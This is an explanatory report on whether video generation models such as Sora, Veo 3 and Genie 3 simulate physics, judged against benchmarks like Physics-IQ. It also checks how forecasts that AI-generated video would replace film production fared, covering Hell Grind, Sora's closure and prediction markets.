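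People did make forecasts about undetectable video, and most of them expected it too early. Li's forecast for 2020 was wrong by his own standard, and the traders who gave realistic animals a 66% chance in September 2024 were wrong about that year. By the end of 2025, a sceptical judge could not name anything wrong with how a generated snake moved across a desert in a few seconds of video, but still rejected leaping dogs and falling goats at a glance.

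## Are video models simulators of the physical world?

Video models generate many clips that look physically right, but in 2026 they were still poor at predicting what happens in real experiments. On a test built from filmed experiments, the best of six models scored about 35 out of 100, where 100 is the level of agreement between two real recordings of the same experiment. OpenAI claimed in February 2024 that larger video models were a promising path to simulators of the world. That may prove right, but it was premature to call Sora a simulator. It is not yet known whether generated video can help a robot choose its actions.

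### What OpenAI claimed

In its report on Sora, OpenAI wrote that its results "suggest that scaling video generation models is a promising path" towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world. The closing sentence is bolder, replacing "suggest" with "demonstrate" and extending the claim to digital worlds and the animals and people in them. Neither sentence gives a date, a test or a required accuracy, so no single result could refute the claim.

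People have read it in at least three ways:

- Plausibility: the clips look physically right to a viewer.
- Prediction: given the start of a real scene, the model generates what would actually happen next.
- Planning: the model predicts the results of different actions well enough to choose between them.

Suppose a ball is rolling towards a glass at the edge of a table. A clip of the glass tipping over and breaking would be plausible. To predict what happens, the model has to determine correctly whether this ball, at this speed, will move the glass far enough to fall. To be useful for planning, it has to show how the result would change if someone rolled the ball more gently.

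Tests of whether a video looks plausible can miss errors of prediction. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a clip one point for each of five physical laws it obeys, such as that solid objects do not pass through each other and that liquids do not flow unnaturally. A clip in which two balls collide and rebound at the wrong speeds could still get all five points. The prompt can also state the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that an apple in a generated clip may fall only because the prompt mentioned it falling.

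Researchers originally used "world model" to mean a learned model that an agent could use to practise before acting, and planning is the use closest to that meaning. Google's *Project Genie* likewise defines a world model as one that predicts how an environment changes and how actions affect it. Sora generates a whole clip at once, so a user cannot act halfway through and see what changes.

### Sora, Veo 3 and Genie 3

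Apart from the consistency of hidden objects, the main evidence that Sora simulated the world was that people and objects shifted as they would in a real three-dimensional scene when the camera moved. Unlike a NeRF, Sora did not have three-dimensional space built into its design, and OpenAI attributed this ability entirely to scale. In some clips a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and in others a man left bite marks in a burger. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora generated the game's world and moved the player around in it.

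Besides the errors with shattering glass and eaten food, OpenAI reported that objects appeared from nowhere in Sora's videos. The clips it published are evidence that Sora can make plausible video, but not that it can predict what would really happen, since nobody filmed a real version of the same scenes for comparison.

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made a broader case for video models in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave Google's Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video carried out the task. "Zero-shot" means that nobody had trained the model for that task. They generated 18,384 videos, testing the model informally on 62 tasks and measuring its scores on seven. In the informal tests, Veo 3 could show objects floating or sinking, and could remove objects from a pile in an order that would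 not make it collapse.

One task was to slide a red circle through a maze without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes at least once in ten tries, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced five months before Veo 3. A model with a one-in-seven chance of solving each maze on a single try would also reach about 78% over ten independent tries.

Veo 3 did worse on other tasks. It scored below chance on puzzles that required it to rotate or reflect an object, and it failed to plan how to move a sofa between rooms through a small door. A language model rewrites users' prompts before Veo receives them, and it probably solved some tasks itself, such as the Sudokus. The researchers checked that a language model could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so the maze results probably come from the video model.

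Wiedemer and colleagues found evidence of plausible physics and of simple planning in drawn mazes, but left the measurement of physical prediction to existing tests. They forecast, without giving a date, that video models would become general-purpose systems for vision, as language models have for text, and would probably replace most specialised vision models once they were cheap and reliable enough.

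Genie 3 adds the interaction that Sora lacked. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced that the model could turn a prompt into a world that users can explore in real time, at 24 frames a second, and that stays consistent for a few minutes. It generates one frame at a time, taking into account up to a minute of what came before, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds*. Users can also change the world with a new prompt while exploring it. The abstract of the NeurIPS keynote *Genie 3* describes this as a way to model counterfactuals.

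A simulated world can be consistent and still get the physics wrong. If every ball in it bounced twice as high as a real one, a user might notice nothing odd, but a robot trained there would learn to reach for the wrong place. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* acknowledges that Genie 3 cannot simulate real locations with perfect accuracy and supports only minutes of interaction. Genie 3 has the right form for planning, but its accuracy needs a separate test.

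### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

When LeCun called generating pixels "wasteful and doomed to failure", he was objecting to what these models predict, not to learning from video. *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators and world models for robots, reports that he considers visual experience important to how people develop their own models of the world. His proposed alternative, V-JEPA, learns to predict an abstract description of parts of a video that have been hidden from it.

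Such a description can leave out unpredictable or irrelevant details, such as leaves moving in the wind, whereas training penalises a pixel generator for errors in those details too. Sora works on compressed video, but OpenAI trained the compression so that a decoder could turn the result back into pixels, which means the compression still has to preserve much of the video's appearance.

One reply is that a model has to get the paths of moving objects right to predict pixels accurately over many scenes, so better physics should lower its errors. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) compares this to how language models learn grammar just by predicting text. The other reply is that people can watch a generated video and see what is wrong with it, which is harder with an abstract description.

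LeCun's argument gives a good reason to expect pixel prediction to be inefficient, but inefficiency alone does not doom it. Language models also train on a lot of irrelevant detail. Whether pixel prediction is doomed depends on whether video models learn rules that work in new situations. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University designed an experiment to test this.

### Learning physics from moving balls

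Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on short videos from a simple two-dimensional simulation of coloured balls, where the correct outcome was always known. The videos showed three kinds of event: one ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding and bouncing apart, and one ball falling along a curve. The generators were diffusion transformers, the same general design as Sora. Each received the first three frames of a video, enough to work out the speed, and had to generate the rest.

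The researchers then measured the balls' speeds in the generated videos and averaged their differences from the correct speeds. After training on 3 million videos, the largest fully tested model had an error of 0.012 for constant motion on new videos with sizes and speeds inside the training range. Measuring speeds in the simulator's own videos gave an error of 0.010, so the model was almost perfect within that range.

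Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times its error inside the range. Training on more videos did not reliably reduce errors outside the range. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 after 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. A larger model did no better. The models had therefore not learned the general rule that a ball keeps its speed unless something acts on it, which would have applied to faster balls too.

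Further experiments suggested that the models were instead imitating the nearest case in their training data. Kang and colleagues trained a model on balls moving right at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and tested it on slower ones. The generated balls sped up towards the training range. When the training videos also included mirror images, in which balls moved left, some slow balls going right suddenly turned round, apparently because the nearest training case was a ball going left.

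To find out what made a case "near", the researchers trained a model on red balls and blue squares and then showed it a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square. Red squares also turned into balls, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests. The model had kept the colour and changed the shape to match a familiar case. Similar comparisons of the other properties showed that the model was most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, speed and then shape. This might help explain why objects in generated videos often change shape, though real videos have far more varied objects.

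The models did much better at new combinations of familiar things. In a second simulated world, each video showed a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as bars and jars, falling and hitting one another. Of the 70 possible combinations, the researchers kept ten for testing. People judged 67% of the test videos physically abnormal when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% with 60. The number of training videos also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so variety was not the only change. The judgements measured plausibility, which is easier to achieve than correct speeds.

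Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone is not enough for video models to discover physical laws. Their experiment is strong evidence about the models they trained but weaker evidence about Sora or Veo, because their largest model had 456 million parameters and they used no ordinary video. Much of the web's video, used as training data, would cover a far wider range of speeds and objects. Their models did well at filling narrow gaps in the middle of the training range, so broad enough data might make accurate extrapolation unnecessary for most uses. CLIP overcame many failures of image recognition this way. But Kang and colleagues argue that real scenes vary in so many ways at once that covering them all would be very hard.

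Their result does not show that LeCun's alternative is better either, because they tested only video generators. A model that predicts abstract descriptions might also have imitated the nearest case.

### Generated videos against filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues avoided the artificial look of simulated balls by filming real experiments. Their test, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenes, such as a line of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each scene twice from three angles with fixed cameras. A video model receives either the first three seconds or a single frame and generates the next five seconds. It usually also receives a description that does not give away the outcome.

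A program compares the generated video with the real one. One of its measures is where movement occurs:

overlap = area that moves in both videos ÷ area that moves in at least one.

Three other measures cover timing, the amount of movement and the difference between pixels. The final score is relative to how well the second real take matches the first, so models are not penalized for variation between takes of the same experiment.

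The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 out of 100, which is not the percentage of experiments it got right. Its average overlap was 0.204, compared with 0.678 for two real takes. If the two videos being compared have equal amounts of movement, about a third of VideoPoet's movement was in the right place, compared with about four fifths for a second real take. VideoPoet did well on some scenes, such as paint smeared on glass, but failed on others, such as a ball dropping into a crate.

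Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0, but its videos looked the most realistic. Motamed and colleagues measured realism by showing a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a real and a generated video of each scene and asking which was generated. Gemini was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to guessing, and at least 74.8% of the time for every other model. Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and the physics score was −0.46, which was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that realism and physical understanding are unrelated.

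With only eight models, that conclusion is too strong. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.36, which is compatible with a strong negative relationship or a modest positive one. Sora also lost points because it often cut to another shot when told to keep the camera still, which is a failure to follow instructions, not a physics error. The narrower claim that a realistic video can be physically wrong is well supported. In one example, each frame looks good, but when a burning match touches water, a candle appears from nowhere, already lit by the match.

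### Physics scores in 2026

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found that some of the low scores came from faults in the test. Of its 198 prompts, 69 were unclear. One did not say how fast a tennis ball was rolling, which nobody could tell from a single frame. In 59 of the videos, something unrelated to the experiment moved. The researchers corrected these faults, wrote clearer prompts and changed the scoring so that every scene counts equally. They then tested six models:

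| Model | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video (xAI) | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI), April 2026 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

On the original test, the best of these models was only about six points ahead of VideoPoet. But the six models do not include Veo, and Sora 2 had done better in an earlier run, scoring 42.8 in October 2025, soon after its release. Its score fell to 13.5 by December and was 12.7 in April 2026. Camera movement probably explains part of the low score, because clearer prompts reduced that movement and doubled the April result to 25.3. Motamed and colleagues had predicted that a later Sora would score much higher if it kept the camera still. The October result fits that prediction, but the later ones show how much the score depends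 on camera movement.

Some newer tests check simpler relationships instead of comparing a video with one exact recording. In *Principia* (2026), for example, a solid and a hollow cylinder roll down a slope. The solid one should reach the bottom first, whatever their weights, because more of the hollow one's mass is at the rim, which makes it harder to spin. A thin-walled cylinder takes about 15% longer. One generator showed the solid cylinder finishing first, but in another's video neither cylinder moved. When springs pushed two blocks of different mass, a generator wrongly made them travel similar distances. The researchers chose these examples, so the results do not show how often the generators fail.

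Events that involve several laws are harder still. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse when, for example, a falling object's final speed had to become the starting speed for the next event. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws.

Two other studies followed up Kang's work. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) trained Wan 2.2 further on up to 500,000 examples of reasoning tasks. The model improved even on kinds of tasks it had not been trained on, but the gains levelled off and a 15% gap remained between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *PhysWeep* (2026) tested whether publicly available generators imitate familiar cases. In 110 attempts at pendulums outside the familiar range, one generator produced only one clip that passed the study's checks, too few to show what it was imitating.

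This evidence suggests that video models can produce plausible video, at least for many everyday scenes, but it seems premature to say that the models of 2024 could predict physical events. It is also too early to rule out that later models will. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that video models capture regularities, such as that objects usually fall, but do not enforce physical laws.

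### Can a robot plan with generated video?

In February 2024, the month of Sora's launch, *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* proposed using video generators as planners and simulators for robots. The generator can take a robot's control signals instead of a written prompt and show what each possible movement would do. Kang and colleagues describe such models for robots and similar ones for driving, which take the driver's actions as input. Rädsch and colleagues cite DreamGen, a 2025 project that uses video world models in robot learning.

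Such projects show that researchers are trying the idea, but a robot may succeed for reasons unrelated to the video model's physics, such as good training on real movements. Wiedemer and colleagues had Veo 3 generate videos of skilled manipulation but did not test a real robot. They cite V-JEPA 2 as work that did. It is a successor to the model LeCun proposed as an alternative to pixel prediction. OpenAI's long-term vision, described in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, goes further and includes simulated copies of people that do tasks inside Sora and report back.

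A video model needs to be more accurate for planning than for making videos to watch, because a planner searches for actions that look successful and so tends to find the model's mistakes. Suppose a robot considers 100 ways to push a box, only one of which works. If the model correctly predicts success for that one but wrongly predicts it for 5% of the others, about six pushes will look successful. A robot that picks one of them at random will choose correctly about one time in six, even though about 95% of the model's predictions were correct.

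A convincing test would use objects and tasks that the video model's developers had not chosen. A robot would use the model to generate the result of each possible action, then carry out the most promising one in the real world. Researchers would compare its success rate with that of an otherwise identical robot without the video model. If the first robot succeeded in 75 of 100 attempts and the second in 60 of 100, the difference would be 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The tests should also include weights and speeds outside the training range, where Kang's models failed.

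Researchers could also run several robot control programs inside the video model and check whether the ones that do best there also do best in reality. To test LeCun's stronger claim, they would have to train one model to generate pixels and another to predict abstract representations, both on the same videos, and compare how well a robot plans with each.

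## Did video generators replace film production as predicted?

Video generators had not replaced film production by the autumn of 2026. Studios used them for parts of their productions. Small companies had made a few feature-length films almost entirely with them, but those films fell well short of a studio release. A forecast that a major production would use generated effects came true within a year. Forecasts that AI would soon make whole films, or do most of an animation studio's work, were too early at best.

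### The predictions and their terms

Joe Russo, who co-directed *Avengers: Endgame*, told the website Collider in April 2023 that there would be a fully AI-generated film within two years. He didn't say how long or how good the film had to be. He also imagined viewers asking a streaming service for a romantic comedy starring themselves and Marilyn Monroe (Landymore, 2026, *Three Years Ago Today, “Avengers” Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be*). Russo sits on the boards of several AI companies, which may have made him more optimistic.

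Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, told a conference in Singapore that a world-class animated film used to take 500 artists five years, and added, "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now". Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* gives the full quotation, and Solzy at the Movies reported it on 9 November 2023. Five hundred artists working for five years is 2,500 artist-years, so a tenth of the labour would be 250. If he meant a tenth of the artists and a tenth of the time, it would be 25.

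The research firm Gartner predicted a major blockbuster that was 90% AI-generated. The Hindu gives the date as 2027, while Richard van Hooijdonk's *How AI is transforming entertainment* says before 2030. The head of Tencent Video, Sun Zhonghuai, expected generative AI to power 10–30% of long-form films and animation by 2026, according to Think Ahead With AI. Nobody can score that forecast without knowing how much AI a film must use to count as powered by it.

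Ben Affleck was the best-known sceptic. In an interview that CNBC's transcript dates to 13 November 2024, he was asked how close a service like Netflix was to producing new James Bond films from scratch. HuffPost's *Ben Affleck's Thoughts On AI In The Movie Industry Go Viral* (2024) quotes him as saying that this was impossible then and "highly unlikely" in the future, and that films would be among the last things AI replaced. But he also expected AI to take over the more laborious and costly parts of film-making and lower costs, Shepparton News (2024) reported. The research company GlobalData estimated in 2024 that AI would take 10 to 30 years to replace specific teams and roles, and 35 to 100 years to fully automate blockbusters, according to Verdict.

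### Which predictions came true?

| Forecast | Due | Result by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report (2023): a Hollywood-grade production uses generative AI for visual effects | 2024 | True |
| Russo (2023): a fully AI-generated film | April 2025 | False for anything like a studio film |
| Katzenberg (2023): a world-class animated film takes less than 10% of the old labour | 9 November 2026 | Published budgets suggest a much smaller saving |
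| Gartner: a blockbuster 90% generated by AI | 2027 or 2030 | Open |
| Affleck (2024): AI unlikely to produce whole films like James Bond | No date | Holding so far |
| GlobalData (2024): AI replaces specific teams and roles | 2034 to 2054 | Open |

The first prediction comes from the State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own forecasts. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts the prediction as correct because Netflix and HBO productions had included AI-generated effects. That seems right, but the prediction only required a production to use the technology somewhere, so a single shot would have been enough.

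Russo's deadline passed in April 2025, and a year later Landymore found nothing close to an AI-generated blockbuster in cinemas. Russo never said "blockbuster", but he was describing films that people would choose for an evening's entertainment. If any AI-generated film counted, his forecast would have come true well before the deadline, since Verdict wrote in 2024 that generative AI could already make low-budget films on its own.

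The most useful production figures for Katzenberg's forecast come from *Critterz*, an animated feature that OpenAI backed. State of AI Report's *The Next AI Backlash Will Be Cultural* puts its budget at about $30 million, compared with $100 million or more for typical studio animation. That saving of about 70% would be very large if the film were as good, but it is well short of the 90% Katzenberg forecast, and his forecast was about labour rather than money.

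Employment is harder to judge. *The Limits of Disruption*, a study of visual-effects work, combined news coverage from the first half of 2025 with interviews. It emphasises that this work has persisted, but interviews cannot measure how many jobs disappeared. A fall in employment would not prove Katzenberg right either, because studios had other reasons to cut staff. Deloitte noted that production costs had generally risen and that very few leading studios were profitable.

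Forecasts can affect an industry before the technology does, and expectations about video generators changed at least one investment decision. The film-maker Tyler Perry paused an $800 million expansion of his studio after seeing a demonstration of Sora in early 2024, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*.

### From *Air Head* to *Hell Grind*

*Air Head*, a short film from spring 2024 about a man with a yellow balloon for a head, was one of the first films that artists outside OpenAI made with Sora. Sora generated every shot, but fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024) describes how much work remained for the three people at Shy Kids, the Toronto company that made the film. They spent about a week and a half to two weeks on it. They corrected the balloon by hand when Sora made it the wrong colour or drew a face on it. They also sped up clips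 that had come out in slow motion, enlarged the low-resolution footage, matched the colours, and supplied the voice and music themselves.

Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, guessed that they generated 300 times as much footage as they used, but warned that his maths was bad. He also said they made "hundreds" of clips of 10 to 20 seconds. Even 999 clips of 20 seconds would total only about 220 times the minute and a half in the film, so the true ratio was probably lower than 300, though still very high.

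In February 2026, a clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, made with ByteDance's generator Seedance 2.0, alarmed a co-writer of *Deadpool*. Enthusiasts said Hollywood was "cooked". The alarm was understandable, since short clips had become much more convincing since *Air Head*, but one clip doesn't show that a generator can sustain two characters and a story through hundreds of shots.

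*Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy, came closer to testing that. The start-up Higgsfield made it to promote its video platform and presented it in Cannes in May 2026. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* points out that this was at a side event, not in the festival itself. According to company figures reported by Screen Daily, 15 directors, cinematographers and editors produced the film in about two weeks, mostly in Almaty, for less than $500,000. The idea and script had taken several years.

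The first 25 minutes of the film took 16,181 generated clips to produce 253 finished shots, or 64 clips per shot. At that rate, the whole film would have taken about 61,000 clips. Higgsfield put the film's computing costs at $400,000, which works out at $6 or $7 per clip. Higgsfield's content lead, Adil Alimzhanov, told the Wall Street Journal that nobody could just ask an AI to "Make me a 95-minute cool video", according to Suggest.

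Two weeks' work by 15 people is about 0.6 of a person-year, several hundred times less than the 250 artist-years that Katzenberg's forecast allows. Whether *Hell Grind* fulfils the forecast therefore depends on whether it counts as "world-class". Patton (2026) reports in *Higgsfield Academy Teaches How to Make AI Movies for Free* that the visuals impressed some viewers, but others criticised the nonsensical plot. The director Chuck Russell found the characters charming, but his company had a partnership with Higgsfield. Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, said a comparable traditional film could cost $50 million, but that comparison is fair only if audiences would accept *Hell Grind* in place of such a film.

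Studios have mostly adopted AI for separate steps of a production. MIPBlog (2026) summarises an analysis by the research firm Ampere, which found AI tools in scripting, shot planning, visual effects, editing and distribution, and pointed to deals with Netflix, Lionsgate and A24. Ampere described AI as professional production infrastructure. Executives interviewed for the consultancy McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* were less impressed, saying that much of the output did not meet premium standards and was not yet good enough to cause meaningful disruption. The two accounts are compatible, because a tool can help plan a scene even if its images never appear on screen.

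### The end of the Sora app

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, six months after launching it as a separate app. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) says the app and website closed on 26 April, and gives 24 September as the closing date for the service that let other companies build on the model.

OpenAI said it was discontinuing Sora to narrow its focus and save staff time and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) also describes an effort to simplify the company's products. Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January its downloads had fallen 45%.

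The closure also ended an agreement under which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters to Sora and invested $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands. In a statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), Disney referred to OpenAI's decision to "exit the video generation business" and said it would keep working with other AI platforms. OpenAI's Sora researchers were to continue work on simulating the world for robotics.

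The closure is fairly weak evidence that generated films are further away, although some forecasters treated it as a sign of delay. A free-to-browse app of short clips can lose money even if the same technology would save a studio millions. But the closure removed one of the best-funded companies from the market, which could slow progress on the long, controllable video that film-makers need.

### What the forecasting crowds expected

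In *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix* (2023), the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects probabilities from many forecasters, asked whether a major streaming service would release an AI-generated film or episode before 1 September 2023. The question required at least 20 minutes of video and excluded productions with only a few generated scenes. The final forecast was 1%, and no such release happened. The Brier penalty is only 0.0001, but this shows little foresight because the final forecast was made just before the question closed.

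Scott Alexander's market on Manifold is about whether an AI will be able to generate a full film from a prompt in early 2028, such as a 120-minute crossover of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production, but it need not be indistinguishable from one, and the system need not be public. The market's probability was about 40% just after Sora's launch, 37% at one point in April 2025, and 26% in April 2026.

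The shorter time left could explain much of the fall in the last of those years, without traders having become much more pessimistic about the technology. If they thought the film was equally likely to arrive in any month, a 37% chance over the 32 or 33 months left in April 2025 would become about 25% over the 20 or 21 months left a year later, which is almost exactly the price at that point. If they thought the film was more likely to arrive near the deadline, as steady progress would suggest, the price should have fallen less, so they had become somewhat more pessimistic.

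The result may depend on what counts as generating a film from a prompt. One trader asked about an AI agent that would write a script, generate each shot with a video model and edit the results. Another thought this would count if a person could get a film from about 20 seconds of prompting. FutureSearch (2026), which builds AI forecasters, thought such a system was the main way the answer could be yes, but still judged a yes very unlikely.

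In February 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus forecasters expected AI to be able to make feature films by 2030. Two related questions on the platform had similar dates in 2025:

| Metaculus question | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critically acclaimed film made wholly by AI | March 2025 | July 2027 | July 2030 | December 2035 |
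| Wholly AI-generated film ranks first on a popular streaming service | October 2025 | January 2027 | June 2029 | July 2038 |

The first row comes from Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023) and the second from Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022). In both, the middle half of the distribution covers more than eight years, so forecasters who expected such a film around 2030 were far from sure of it. Russo's forecast of two years looks much too confident by comparison.

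### Why the bold forecasts fell short

Making shots match is probably a bigger obstacle to producing films than clip length. Shy Kids had no way to keep the same balloon from one shot to the next, so they described it and the character's clothes in great detail in every prompt. Newer systems can take reference pictures of a character, which helps with appearance but doesn't make a performance or a plot consistent over an hour and a half. Clip length is the more obvious limit, but films consist of short shots anyway. FutureSearch found that leading generators in mid-2026 still made clips of roughly 8 to 20 seconds, while shots in the first part of *Hell Grind* averaged about six seconds.

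A director also needs to control what happens within a shot. Cederberg thought Sora produced a requested camera pan about six times in ten. At that rate, a shot with four independent requirements would come out right in about 13% of attempts. Both he and Mashrabov compared the process to a slot machine. Mashrabov said some shots with several characters still took hundreds of tries in 2026, so this problem remained unsolved, though each try had become cheap enough for a small team to keep going.

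Cost was a bigger obstacle for OpenAI than for the makers of *Hell Grind*. OpenAI had to find computing power for a mass-market app, whereas Higgsfield paid for one film, which also advertised its platform. Even if the film's computing had cost ten times as much, *Hell Grind* would still have been cheap for an action film.

Copyright and labour agreements matter more to studios. At the end of 2024, Variety VIP+ named copyright uncertainty and insufficient quality as the two main limits on studios' use of video generators. According to McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production*, several studios have objected that AI companies trained models illegally on their films. Under the 2023 labour agreements, a studio cannot credit an AI as a writer, and it must get an actor's consent to use a digital replica and pay for it. In June 2026 the actors' union approved new terms that push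 producers to bargain over synthetic performers, according to *The AI Movie 'Hell Grind' Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026). These constraints make replacing people with generative AI slower and less profitable, though they don't ban the technology.

Audiences have resisted too, sometimes before seeing the work. *Thanksgiving Day*, an AI short, won the public vote at the Frame Forward festival, but the cinema chain AMC declined to show it after a backlash. According to Duke University, some people called for a boycott of *Stop! That! Train!* over suspected AI shots, though its director denied there were any. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes a 22-year-old who noticed a generated scene in Eli Roth's *Ice Cream Man* and found it off-putting. Roth used AI in only some scenes, and the reaction to a wholly generated film might be stronger.

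Law and public opinion can explain why studios were cautious, but not why independent films such as *Hell Grind* had weak stories and awkward movement. Higgsfield tried to make as much of a feature as possible with AI and still found the output difficult to control. This suggests that the technology was the main reason Russo's forecast failed, although a team with more money and more than two weeks might have made a better film. The causes are harder to separate for Katzenberg's forecast, because it depends on what large studios choose to do as well as on what the tools can do.

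### Were the forecasts early or wrong?

Defenders of the bold forecasts can say that they were just early. *Hell Grind* appeared 13 months after Russo's deadline, a small miss for a prediction about a technology that could barely make a five-second clip when he spoke. More progress may follow soon. Tianwei Yin, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*, expected generators that build a video frame by frame to make five-minute videos within about a year, and hour-long ones not long afterwards.

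This is a reasonable defence of Russo if he meant a film whose pictures all come from AI. It is much weaker if he meant a film that AI makes by itself, since 15 people chose and edited the shots in *Hell Grind*. In his essay *How Far Will AI Video Go?*, the analyst Doug Shapiro separates these two ideas. He expects tools that help people make films to matter a great deal, but thinks a film made from one prompt is unlikely to be watchable soon, if ever.

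Anyone who defends a missed forecast as merely early also needs to give a new date, because otherwise any missed forecast could be defended that way. Forecasts for wholly generated films still differ by decades. The Metaculus forecasters gave even odds that an acclaimed one would appear by 2030, while GlobalData did not expect AI to fully automate blockbusters before about 2059.
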